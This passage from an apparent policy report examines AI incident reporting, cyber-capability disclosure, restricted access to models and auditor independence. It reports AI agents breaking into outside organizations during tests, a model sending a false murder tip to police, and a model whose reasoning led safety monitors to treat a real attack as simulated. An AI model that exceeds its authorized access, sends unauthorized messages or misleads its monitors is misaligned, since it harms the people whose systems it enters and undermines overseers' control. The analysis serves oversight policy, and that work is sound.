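But METR and Redwood agreed not to examine OpenAI's response, so the public got no outside judgement on whether OpenAI contained the agents quickly enough or gave Hugging Face the help it needed. A reporting law would not automatically have provided one. GovAI points out that the EU's rules, under which OpenAI notified the authorities, don't require an independent investigation.

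METR got broader terms for its inquiry into Anthropic. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can see records from outside the period of the break-ins, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Companies can evidently accept more scrutiny than OpenAI did in August. A law could make terms like these the minimum after a serious incident, so that the company under investigation couldn't choose which questions to leave out.

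### Restraint without a legal duty

Voluntary cooperation has produced more information than California's SB 53, the only American state reporting system in force. The Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's threshold, so the public learned more about it from OpenAI, METR and Redwood than California could have demanded in an incident report.

Developers also slowed their own work. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of the break-ins. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes further steps, including a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. After the October disclosures, Anthropic turned off internet access for Claude in all internal tests, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times. *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue,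 Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a syndicated story in NDTV Profit, says the company restricted only some types of access.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. A delayed release costs a company money and may help its rivals, so these decisions are better evidence of good faith than a signed pledge. No state reporting law required them. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again, and a company under more financial pressure might decide differently.

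Cooperation has worked well when immediate publication would have been dangerous. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and companies assessed the discoveries together and found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The statement did not name the affected systems, which gives their owners time to replace them before attackers learn which ones are vulnerable, but also prevents outsiders from checking the assessment. A law could also require such confidential notice, but these developers gave it voluntarily.

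### A reporting duty with no stated penalty

The White House's August framework for testing models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents their models caused before release, Axios found in September. The administration's position changed on 9 October, when Anthropic told it about the misuse of government websites, which affected the White House among other organizations. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had created five days earlier, said that notifying affected parties and repairing the harm was "not optional", Khaleej Times reported.

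The task force stated no penalty and, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios, did not explain how officials would check compliance. A week later, MeriTalk (2026) reported that the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting requirements. He would have little reason to do so if the statement of 9 October had already created a binding one. Officials discussed no new laws or rules at the first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to a White House account cited in Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

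The demand therefore depends on the government's other ways of pressuring companies. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said it would rely on existing criminal and civil law and work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* notes legal experts' doubts that those laws fit well, because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Federal hacking law, for instance, mostly punishes intentional access, so Anthropic could reply that it had told its models they had no internet access and had never intended them to enter anyone's computers.

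The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will organize criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures. This could make companies take the October demand seriously, but it could also make them more cautious about what they write down, because nobody has told them how much credit they would get for coming forward.

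This leaves companies with some of the disadvantages of a legal duty and few of the advantages. A statute would define an incident, set a deadline and let a company challenge a penalty in court. The task force has warned that it will not tolerate "delayed notification", but has not said how long a company may take. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department and another vice chair, is designing the reporting system. Companies may have clearer instructions by 12 February 2027, when the task force's 120-day period, counted from the meeting on 15 October, ends.

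### The federal incident practices

The government gave companies more practical help on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents in training and testing. The National Law Review (2026) summarizes them. Several would have addressed the causes of this year's incidents:

- assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up of a test;
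- keep agents away from the systems that monitor them, and attack the monitors to see whether they can be fooled;
- preserve the model's weights, its reasoning and time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter;
- have people check the important facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family;
- notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target.

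The advice on different model families is particularly relevant to Anthropic, which used Claude to search for Claude's misconduct. When Anthropic tested one group of new monitors on records of the break-ins, the monitors missed the attack by Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the attack as part of a simulation. A monitor built on another company's model might make the same mistake, but it would be less likely to share all of Claude's weaknesses.

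After meeting any legal duties, companies are supposed to share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The definitions cover episodes that involve no hacking, such as unauthorized messages to outsiders, so the false murder tip would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the break-ins would, because an incident requires "uninstructed" actions and Anthropic had instructed its models to break into something, without telling them where they could look. The break-ins should probably count, since nobody directed the models at those organizations, but a company that didn't want to report them could argue otherwise.

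The National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that ignored the practices could then lose a negligence case even if Congress never passed a reporting law. This would pressure companies to take precautions, but only after someone had been harmed, discovered the cause and sued.

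### Legal protection for companies that report

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats in the ways it specifies. In September, Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that this protection would expire on the 30th unless Congress acted, and that its expiry could affect companies' decisions about whether to disclose flaws.

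Even with that act in force, the protection covers sharing information, not the damage an agent has done, so it would not stop a company in Hugging Face's position from suing over the break-in. Congress could encourage reporting by reducing government penalties for companies that report promptly and completely, while leaving private claims alone. An agency that relies on voluntary reports can promise leniency only within its own powers.

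### The dispute over British testing

The federal government has also limited whom developers may cooperate with. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An administration official said this had been its policy for every new frontier model, to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic, which had already withheld Mythos 5.1, said it was working with the government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible.

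The American concern is reasonable, since a foreign agency with early access would learn of weaknesses in American systems before their owners could fix them. But the delay could leave more problems undiscovered. AISI's findings about Astra's supply-chain attacks came from tests of a version that OpenAI had not yet released. Under the new arrangement, similar findings might come too late for a developer to act on before release.

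The September request to Anthropic and OpenAI was not an order, but they had reason to take it seriously. Anthropic had received an export-control letter in June, and a company that refused the request could expect a similar letter. The UK, meanwhile, had no legal power to require the access it had been getting.

Other governments are now considering duties for AI companies. On 12 October the UK government said it would look at how to identify and report near misses and explore strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). In Australia, a rapid government review recommended that AI companies report misaligned behaviour and security incidents immediately, with criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*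 adds that the government may decide it needs to do less if companies improve their standards voluntarily.

### What the next year's record could settle

The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, while federal reporting will probably still lack a statutory penalty for at least part of that year. The same few companies will operate under both systems, which should make the two easier to compare than in 2026.

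The case for voluntary cooperation would be much stronger if developers found most incidents within days and told the affected parties within 72 hours of finding them. It would help if companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI searched their own records and published the results, even when they found nothing. METR would also need to complete its inquiry into Anthropic and publish its criticisms. If state offices then received almost nothing that companies had not already disclosed, the legal duties would have added little information, although they might still have encouraged companies to be candid.

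The case for a legal duty would be stronger if victims, journalists or outside researchers were repeatedly the first to find serious incidents, or if a developer turned out to have known about one for weeks and told nobody. It would also be stronger if companies gave state or European authorities important facts that they had left out of their voluntary reports. If a developer ignored the Super Intelligence Force and faced no consequences, that would show that "not optional" had meant little in practice.

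The delays between an incident, its discovery and the first notice are more useful than the number of reports alone, which could rise because models were causing more trouble or because companies were looking harder. Companies could publish the dates of these events without naming the victims or revealing how an attack worked.

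## Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

Disclosing the dates of an incident does little to help an attacker, but other kinds of openness carry more risk. A developer can announce what a model can do, let people use it, or publish the software flaws it finds, and each has a different balance of harm and benefit. In April 2026, Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability, gave only selected partners access to the model, and kept most of the flaws it found confidential while maintainers worked on fixes.

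### When disclosure improves security

Computer security experts often say "there is no security through obscurity", while the military warns that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) explained how both can be right. Defenders can use disclosed information to fix weaknesses and attackers can use it to exploit them, so disclosure improves security only if it helps defenders more.

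In Swire's model, secrecy works best against a first attack. A pit hidden under leaves may catch the first intruder, but later ones will know where it is. Secrecy therefore loses value when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. Attackers can do all of this easily on the internet, and defenders can change their software once they know about a flaw, so secrecy usually does less to protect widely used software than to protect a military plan.

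Some information greatly helps both attackers and defenders. The details of an unpatched flaw let a network's owner block an attack, but they also let a criminal write one. Under the model, sharing such details with a limited group of defenders seems better than publishing them. Anthropic's partner programme and the new federal clearinghouse for software flaws both share details this way.

Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity thought Swire had underestimated how far computers differ from physical objects. Aitel (2004) argued that people notice a missing chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. This makes the effects of secrecy hard to measure, because a flaw can look harmless when its victims haven't noticed the attacks. Another reader, Byrden (2004), replied in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that disclosure isn't all or nothing, since its supporters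 don't want every detail published.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) agreed that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but argued that nobody can assume the same for AI research. The balance depends on whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether an adequate defence exists. A software maker can send one patch to millions of computers, but there is no equivalent for a new pathogen or for people's tendency to believe a convincing fake voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted the AI field to learn from several neighbouring disciplines instead of copying its rules from computer security, but they did not conclude that AI research should be secret.

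### Evidence from ordinary software

The main evidence on patching comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), which combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a coordination centre that passed reports to vendors. Disclosure made vendors 2.37 times as likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, which suggests that a trusted coordinator can speed up patching too.

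Flaws were not disclosed at random, so these estimates depend on adjustments for differences between flaws. When the blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the team's data for 2001 to 2003 without such adjustments, the curves did not show the expected benefit from publicity, possibly because finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed those first.

In 2006, Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang also studied attacks, using decoy computers set up to attract hackers. On average, flaws with a patch drew more attacks than unpatched flaws, whether those were secret or public. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw caused attacks to spike and then decline, whereas releasing one for a public flaw reduced attacks. The spike probably occurred because attackers can see from a patch which code has changed.

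A simple calculation combines the two effects. Suppose attackers make *a* attacks a day while a flaw is secret and *b* a day once it is public, and the vendor would take *T* days to patch it in secret. If publication saves 29 days, it reduces the total number of attacks before the patch when:

*b*(*T* − 29) < *aT*

If *T* is 60, publication helps only if it less than doubles the daily rate of attack. This calculation leaves out precautions that owners could take once warned, such as turning off the vulnerable feature.

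The rate can rise far more than that. In October 2026 researchers found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the hours before the public announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and later millions, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026). These figures are for attempts, not successful break-ins. The early attempts show that some attackers already knew about the flaws, so keeping them secret would have left website owners exposed without a warning.

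The usual compromise is to tell the vendor privately and publish after a patch or a deadline. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examined a random sample of 312 of 735 flaws in Java software and found that most vendors released a fix before announcing the flaw. The results from 2001 to 2003 are therefore better evidence on the value of a credible deadline than on whether to publish everything at once.

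Publishing code that exploits a flaw is harder to justify. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 exploited flaws. Kenna's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days when someone published exploit code before a patch was available. The company acknowledged that publication may instead help defenders detect attacks that were already happening. The sample also left out flaws with no known exploitation, so it can't show how often publication does no harm.

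### Announcing what a model can do

A statement that a model can break into a simulated network gives attackers no instructions, and if the model is closed, they may not be able to use it. Defenders learn from it how urgently they need to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the jump in ability shown by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April prompted international warnings.

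A published warning about an open model also tells attackers which one to download, but they could find that out themselves at little cost. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its 32-step simulation costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model. A small hospital or town council is less likely to run such tests, so it gains more from a published warning than a skilled attacker does.

Publishing details is more dangerous than publishing headline results. If a developer released the exact prompts a model used to get past biosecurity screening, others could repeat the method, and screening companies might need months to respond.

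Companies also consider their competitors when deciding what to disclose. Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as two largely independent incentives. An alarming test result can be good advertising because it shows how capable the product is. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If every developer had to publish a standard set of results, companies would have less control over which ones the public sees.

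### Who gets the strongest cyber models

Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, some of which work in energy, water, healthcare and communications, from more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a successful attack on any of the new partners' systems could affect more than 100 million people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. New partners had to meet the company's security requirements.

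On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme that had given vetted security teams its less powerful models with reduced safeguards. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) describe three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join |
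|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
| Red Team | Also authorized attacks on systems to test them | Organizations only, after a business check and with phishing-resistant logins |
| Specialized | Also tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government, including existing Glasswing members |

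OpenAI relies heavily on identity checks. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which it started in February 2026, people and companies that verify their identity get fewer refusals when they do security work. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests. The company planned to widen access, with less restrictive safeguards, through its Daybreak programme.

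Anthropic's tiers admit more people than Glasswing did in April, but a freelance penetration tester can't join the Red Team tier, and a newcomer with no record of reported flaws may not qualify as a researcher for the Defense tier. Both can still use Anthropic's public models to check their own code, subject to restrictions. A safe harbor for independent researchers would protect them from punishment but wouldn't give them access to a stronger model.

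Small organizations may lack the staff to use Mythos even if Anthropic admits them. A rural water company benefits when a partner repairs a widely used program, but gets no help with old or custom software that no partner examines. Other countries depend on decisions made in the United States, where the government now helps decide who enters the Specialized tier. In June, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly still negotiating the terms of its access.

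A law could address some of this without making the models public. It could require these programmes to publish their criteria and give reasons for their decisions, as Longpre and colleagues proposed for research access. It could also require developers to report how many applicants they accept from each country and type of organization.

### The lead over open models

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get an equally capable one. In July 2026 AISI estimated this delay by matching two leading open models with closed models of similar ability and counting the months between their release dates. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In a 32-step simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost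 seven months before it.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considered the simulation weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because AISI has fewer simulations. It also said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

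Adding four to seven months to Mythos Preview's debut in April gives a date between August and November 2026 for an open model of similar ability. AISI warned against this kind of prediction, because its estimate doesn't show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they don't, restriction will give defenders more time to prepare.

Keeping a model closed could also give defenders less time, because a thief who copied its weights would not have to wait for an open one. And because GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview in some tests, the value of Anthropic's restraint depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards. A law that set minimum conditions for releasing any model above a given threshold of cyber capability would prevent one American company from undoing another's precautions.

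Open models help defenders too. A company can run one on its own computers without sending confidential code to a developer, and nobody can change or withdraw the version it relies on. For people Anthropic and OpenAI turn away, an open model may be the strongest one they can use without restrictions. But a developer can't cut off attackers once it has published the weights.

### How defenders have used the time

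Several counts of the flaws found using Anthropic's models have appeared since May. They overlap and use different definitions, so adding them together would give a misleading total.

| Count | Flaws | Recorded fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scan of 281 open-source projects, to 22 May | 23,019 candidates; outside firms reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726 | 97 |
| Anthropic's public record, to 2 November | 37,966 findings; 5,276 listed as valid and unique | 217 |
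| Survey of 33 organizations for April to July, plus Anthropic's own verified findings to October | About 134,500 | Over 9,300 patches |

The partners' figures look better partly because many partners can repair their own products, while Anthropic has to send its open-source findings to others, often volunteers. Even so, the partners' 9,300 patches for 134,500 flaws imply a fix rate of about 7%, unless single patches fixed many flaws. In the public record, the rate is about 4%, with 217 fixes for 5,276 valid flaws. That record covers almost seven months, the upper end of AISI's estimate of the time gained by restriction.

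Many of the remaining flaws may not matter much. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports an analysis by Echo, a company that sells software security. Mythos rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, but only one kept that rating after review. In one program, an attacker would need a privileged internal credential that few outsiders could obtain. Echo also noted that the 1,900 candidates sent for outside review were probably not a random sample, so the share of real flaws among the rest may be lower than the 91% found in that review.

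*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This might mean that the flaws were minor, that fixes arrived in time, or that attackers had easier methods. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the maintainer of curl judged that 19 of 34 reports he analysed did not describe vulnerabilities.

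Flaws can get fixed faster when a company assigns engineers to the work. Red Hat says its Lightwell project has repaired more than 400 new flaws in Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). A separate service gives selected business customers priority. Organizations that already had strong security teams are therefore often the first to benefit from restricted access.

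### Publishing flaws when exploits are cheap

AI may change the balance that Arora and colleagues measured, because it makes a published flaw easier to exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. The model wrote a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. These tests left out some of the browser's defences, and each started from a known crash. In another test, Anthropic used a known Linux flaw to gain full control of a machine in less than a day for less than $2,000.

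An attacker with a similar model could study a new patch, work out which flaw it fixes, and attack people who haven't installed it yet. The median organization needs 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers are known to be exploiting, up from 32, according to Verizon figures cited in GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026).

Patches only help if people can install them, so it makes sense to release them with few technical details, send them automatically where possible, and hold back exploit code. Keeping a flaw secret for a long time before patching it is also riskier than it used to be, because another model may find it. Anthropic's public record marks 1,654 of its 7,349 listed findings as duplicates. If many of these repeated other people's reports, attackers could probably have found those flaws too.

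### The federal clearinghouse

The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings and organize patches. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the defence department run it. An official said that one aim was to stop people duplicating work on the same flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

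Gold Eagle is voluntary and doesn't order companies to fix anything. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Treasury secretary in June that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

In August CISA opened Gold Eagle, a reporting service that checks submissions and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the agency's standards become cases in VINCE, its existing system for telling vendors about flaws (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Gold Eagle therefore mainly adds a faster way to sort reports.

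The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritize flaws, but gave no figures. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reported that by 28 October the system was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said that most flaws "can be safely ignored" and urged agencies to concentrate on systems connected to the internet and flaws that attackers already use. Experts interviewed in Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with setting priorities.

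Companies have reasons not to report flaws to Gold Eagle, the White House's AI-backed initiative for coordinating cybersecurity vulnerabilities. A central store of unpatched flaws would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. When Gold Eagle started, the government had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies might hesitate to report flaws that have no fix, because it was unclear how the law would protect them. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, thought the system could be especially useful to local governments and other small operators that can't find flaws themselves.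 That would partly make up for their exclusion from the strongest models, but only if developers and large companies report what they find.

### Measurements that would help

Developers could compare attempts to misuse a model in the weeks before and after they publish test results on its capabilities. A sharp rise would suggest that publication attracts attackers. A survey of hospitals, utilities and local governments could show whether they responded, for example by installing patches sooner. If neither attackers nor defenders changed their behaviour, publication would have had little effect on security in the short term, though it might still help legislators and customers judge the developer.

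The best test of restricted access is how many serious flaws defenders have patched in exposed systems by the time an open model matches the restricted one. AISI could determine when that happens by running the same tests on each new open model. Investigators could record which models attackers used in real breaches. The case for restriction would be weak if most serious flaws were still unpatched after seven months, or if attackers continued to rely on stolen passwords and other old methods. It would be strong if attacks on unpatched systems rose soon after a capable open model appeared. Biology would need separate evidence, because the lag AISI measured covers only cyber tasks.

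For software flaws, researchers need to know how often someone else finds a flaw while it is still confidential, how soon attacks begin after a patch, and how long users take to install the patch. CISA could also run an experiment that the early studies couldn't. For less severe flaws, it could randomly give vendors 45 or 90 days before publication, then compare how quickly they released patches and how many attacks followed. Gold Eagle's cases could supply the sample if the government kept and published the dates.

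## Who pays, and how payment affects independence

When an AI model finds a flaw in a widely used program, a maintainer has to check the report and write a fix, often without pay. The AI developer earns money from the model, and everyone who uses the program benefits from the repair. A law on disclosure or testing would change who bears burdens like these. It could also change what the public learns, because an auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to judge it leniently.

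| Cost | Who pays now | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing reports and keeping records | Developers | Governments, customers and the public |
| Waiting to release a model | Developers, and customers who want the model | People whom a review protects |
| Government tests and enforcement | Taxpayers | The public, and developers who learn of flaws |
| Tests by non-profits | Largely donors; developers supply access | The public and developers |
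| Independent research | Researchers and their employers, who also take the legal risk | Developers, who get the findings free, and users |
| Checking and patching software | Software companies and maintainers, many of them unpaid | Everyone who uses the software |
| Damage from incidents | Victims, unless the developer compensates them | Nobody |

### Reports and enforcement

Writing reports appears to cost little. In a 2024 Federal Register proposal, the Commerce Department estimated that it would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs. The department expected at most 15 companies to report. If 15 shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time. If only five had to report, each would need half of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year. The estimate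 excludes the tests themselves and the separate survey planned for biological models.

*SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, estimates what California's law would cost the state but not what it would cost developers. The state's Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first budget year and $2 million a year after that for eight staff and outside consultants. The department said it could not carry out the bill without extra money, and the bill appropriated none.

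Those figures describe the July 2025 version of the bill, under which the Attorney General would have received incident reports and, from 2030, summaries of compulsory annual audits. Legislators later moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits, but the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) repeated the old estimate in September. The Department of Justice may therefore need less than $2 million, while the emergency office has costs that the estimate leaves out. The same analysis lists $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to checking developers.

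The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, argued that the bill's duties were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. This is plausible for a company that already tests its models and publishes a framework. A company that does neither would have to spend more, but the law is meant to change such companies. California's figures are a poor guide to costs elsewhere, since New York has a dedicated office for its law and the EU requires tests as well as reports.

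### What a 30-day wait costs

Delay could hurt a developer much more than paperwork. The top model on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of capability, has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A 30-day wait equals about 61% of that time. But Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for roughly a year and its o1 for a little over three months, so the same wait would have equalled about 8% of GPT-4's lead and a third of o1's.

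The 61% figure assumes that the developer does nothing else useful during the review and that its rivals don't have to wait. A better estimate of the share of a lead that a developer loses is:

(*d* − *o* − *r*) ÷ *L*

Here *d* is the length of the review, *o* is the number of those days the developer would have spent preparing the release anyway, *r* is the number of days the law delays the next rival's model, and *L* is how long the model would have led. With a 30-day review and a 49-day lead, 15 days of overlap reduce the loss from 61% to 31% of the lead. If the law also delays the rival by 15 days, the developer loses none of its lead.

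In that last case, the developer would still receive its first revenue later, and customers would wait longer for the model. For a rival not covered by the law, such as a Chinese developer, *r* is zero. A model that would have led for less than a month might never take the lead.

Losing first place doesn't end sales, however, because many customers choose a model for its price or keep the one they have already built their software around. The 61% measures time at the top of an index, so it can't be converted directly into lost revenue.

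### Costs for testers, maintainers and victims

Taxpayers already pay for government testing. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Independent researchers have no such budget, and their costs depend heavily on the model. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, so 40 attempts would cost about $48. If a closed model cost $10 per million tokens and each attempt used the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed in its tests, one attempt would cost $1,000 and 40 would cost $40,000, although discounts for repeated text could reduce the bill. Free access of the kind that signatories of the EU code promise to evaluators would cover this cost, whereas a safe harbor would only protect researchers from lawsuits.

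Software companies and maintainers have had much more work since Mythos was released. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Many of those organizations have paid security teams, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software often have none.

Anthropic's public record listed 5,276 valid and unique findings by November. If we assume a maintainer needs four hours to understand and confirm each one, that comes to about 21,000 hours before anyone writes a fix. This is over four times what the Commerce Department expected all AI developers to spend on a year of reporting, and it excludes the time maintainers lose on reports that turn out to be wrong. A developer could reduce the burden by checking its findings first, sending a tested patch with each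 report, or paying the maintainer. Laws that regulate only how developers describe their own models leave this work with maintainers.

Victims of an incident have to investigate it, repair their systems and perhaps tell their customers. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organizations affected by its visa applications and to patch their systems. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk. This was the administration's position, not a rule that a victim could enforce. A small organization may also never ask for compensation if a lawsuit would cost more than it lost in the incident.

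### When a developer chooses its auditor

An auditor hired by a developer knows that the developer can hire someone else next time. Illinois will forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, but that rule doesn't protect the auditor's next contract. Each contract matters a great deal because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with two equally valuable AI clients loses half its income when one leaves, whereas an accounting firm with 1,000 equal clients loses 0.1%.

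Being paid by the developer can affect an auditor's findings even if the auditor is honest. When the evidence is unclear, the auditor may accept the developer's explanation or not ask for more records. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of credit ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

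Reformers have tried to weaken this dependence in financial auditing and credit rating. After accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to payment in advance. An agency would then not lose its fee by giving a poor rating, though the company issuing the bond could still take its next one to a different agency.

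Payment is only one way a developer can influence an auditor. A confidentiality agreement let OpenAI block parts of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, but developers can still refuse to give it a model. To be independent, an auditor needs income that the developer doesn't control and a secure right to see the evidence and publish its conclusions.

### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when a regulator takes the choice of auditor away from the company. The Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The system had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification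 for false reports.

Audit prices were a sign that the system wasn't working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300 at the time). At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

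The trial covered 473 plants near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
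- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

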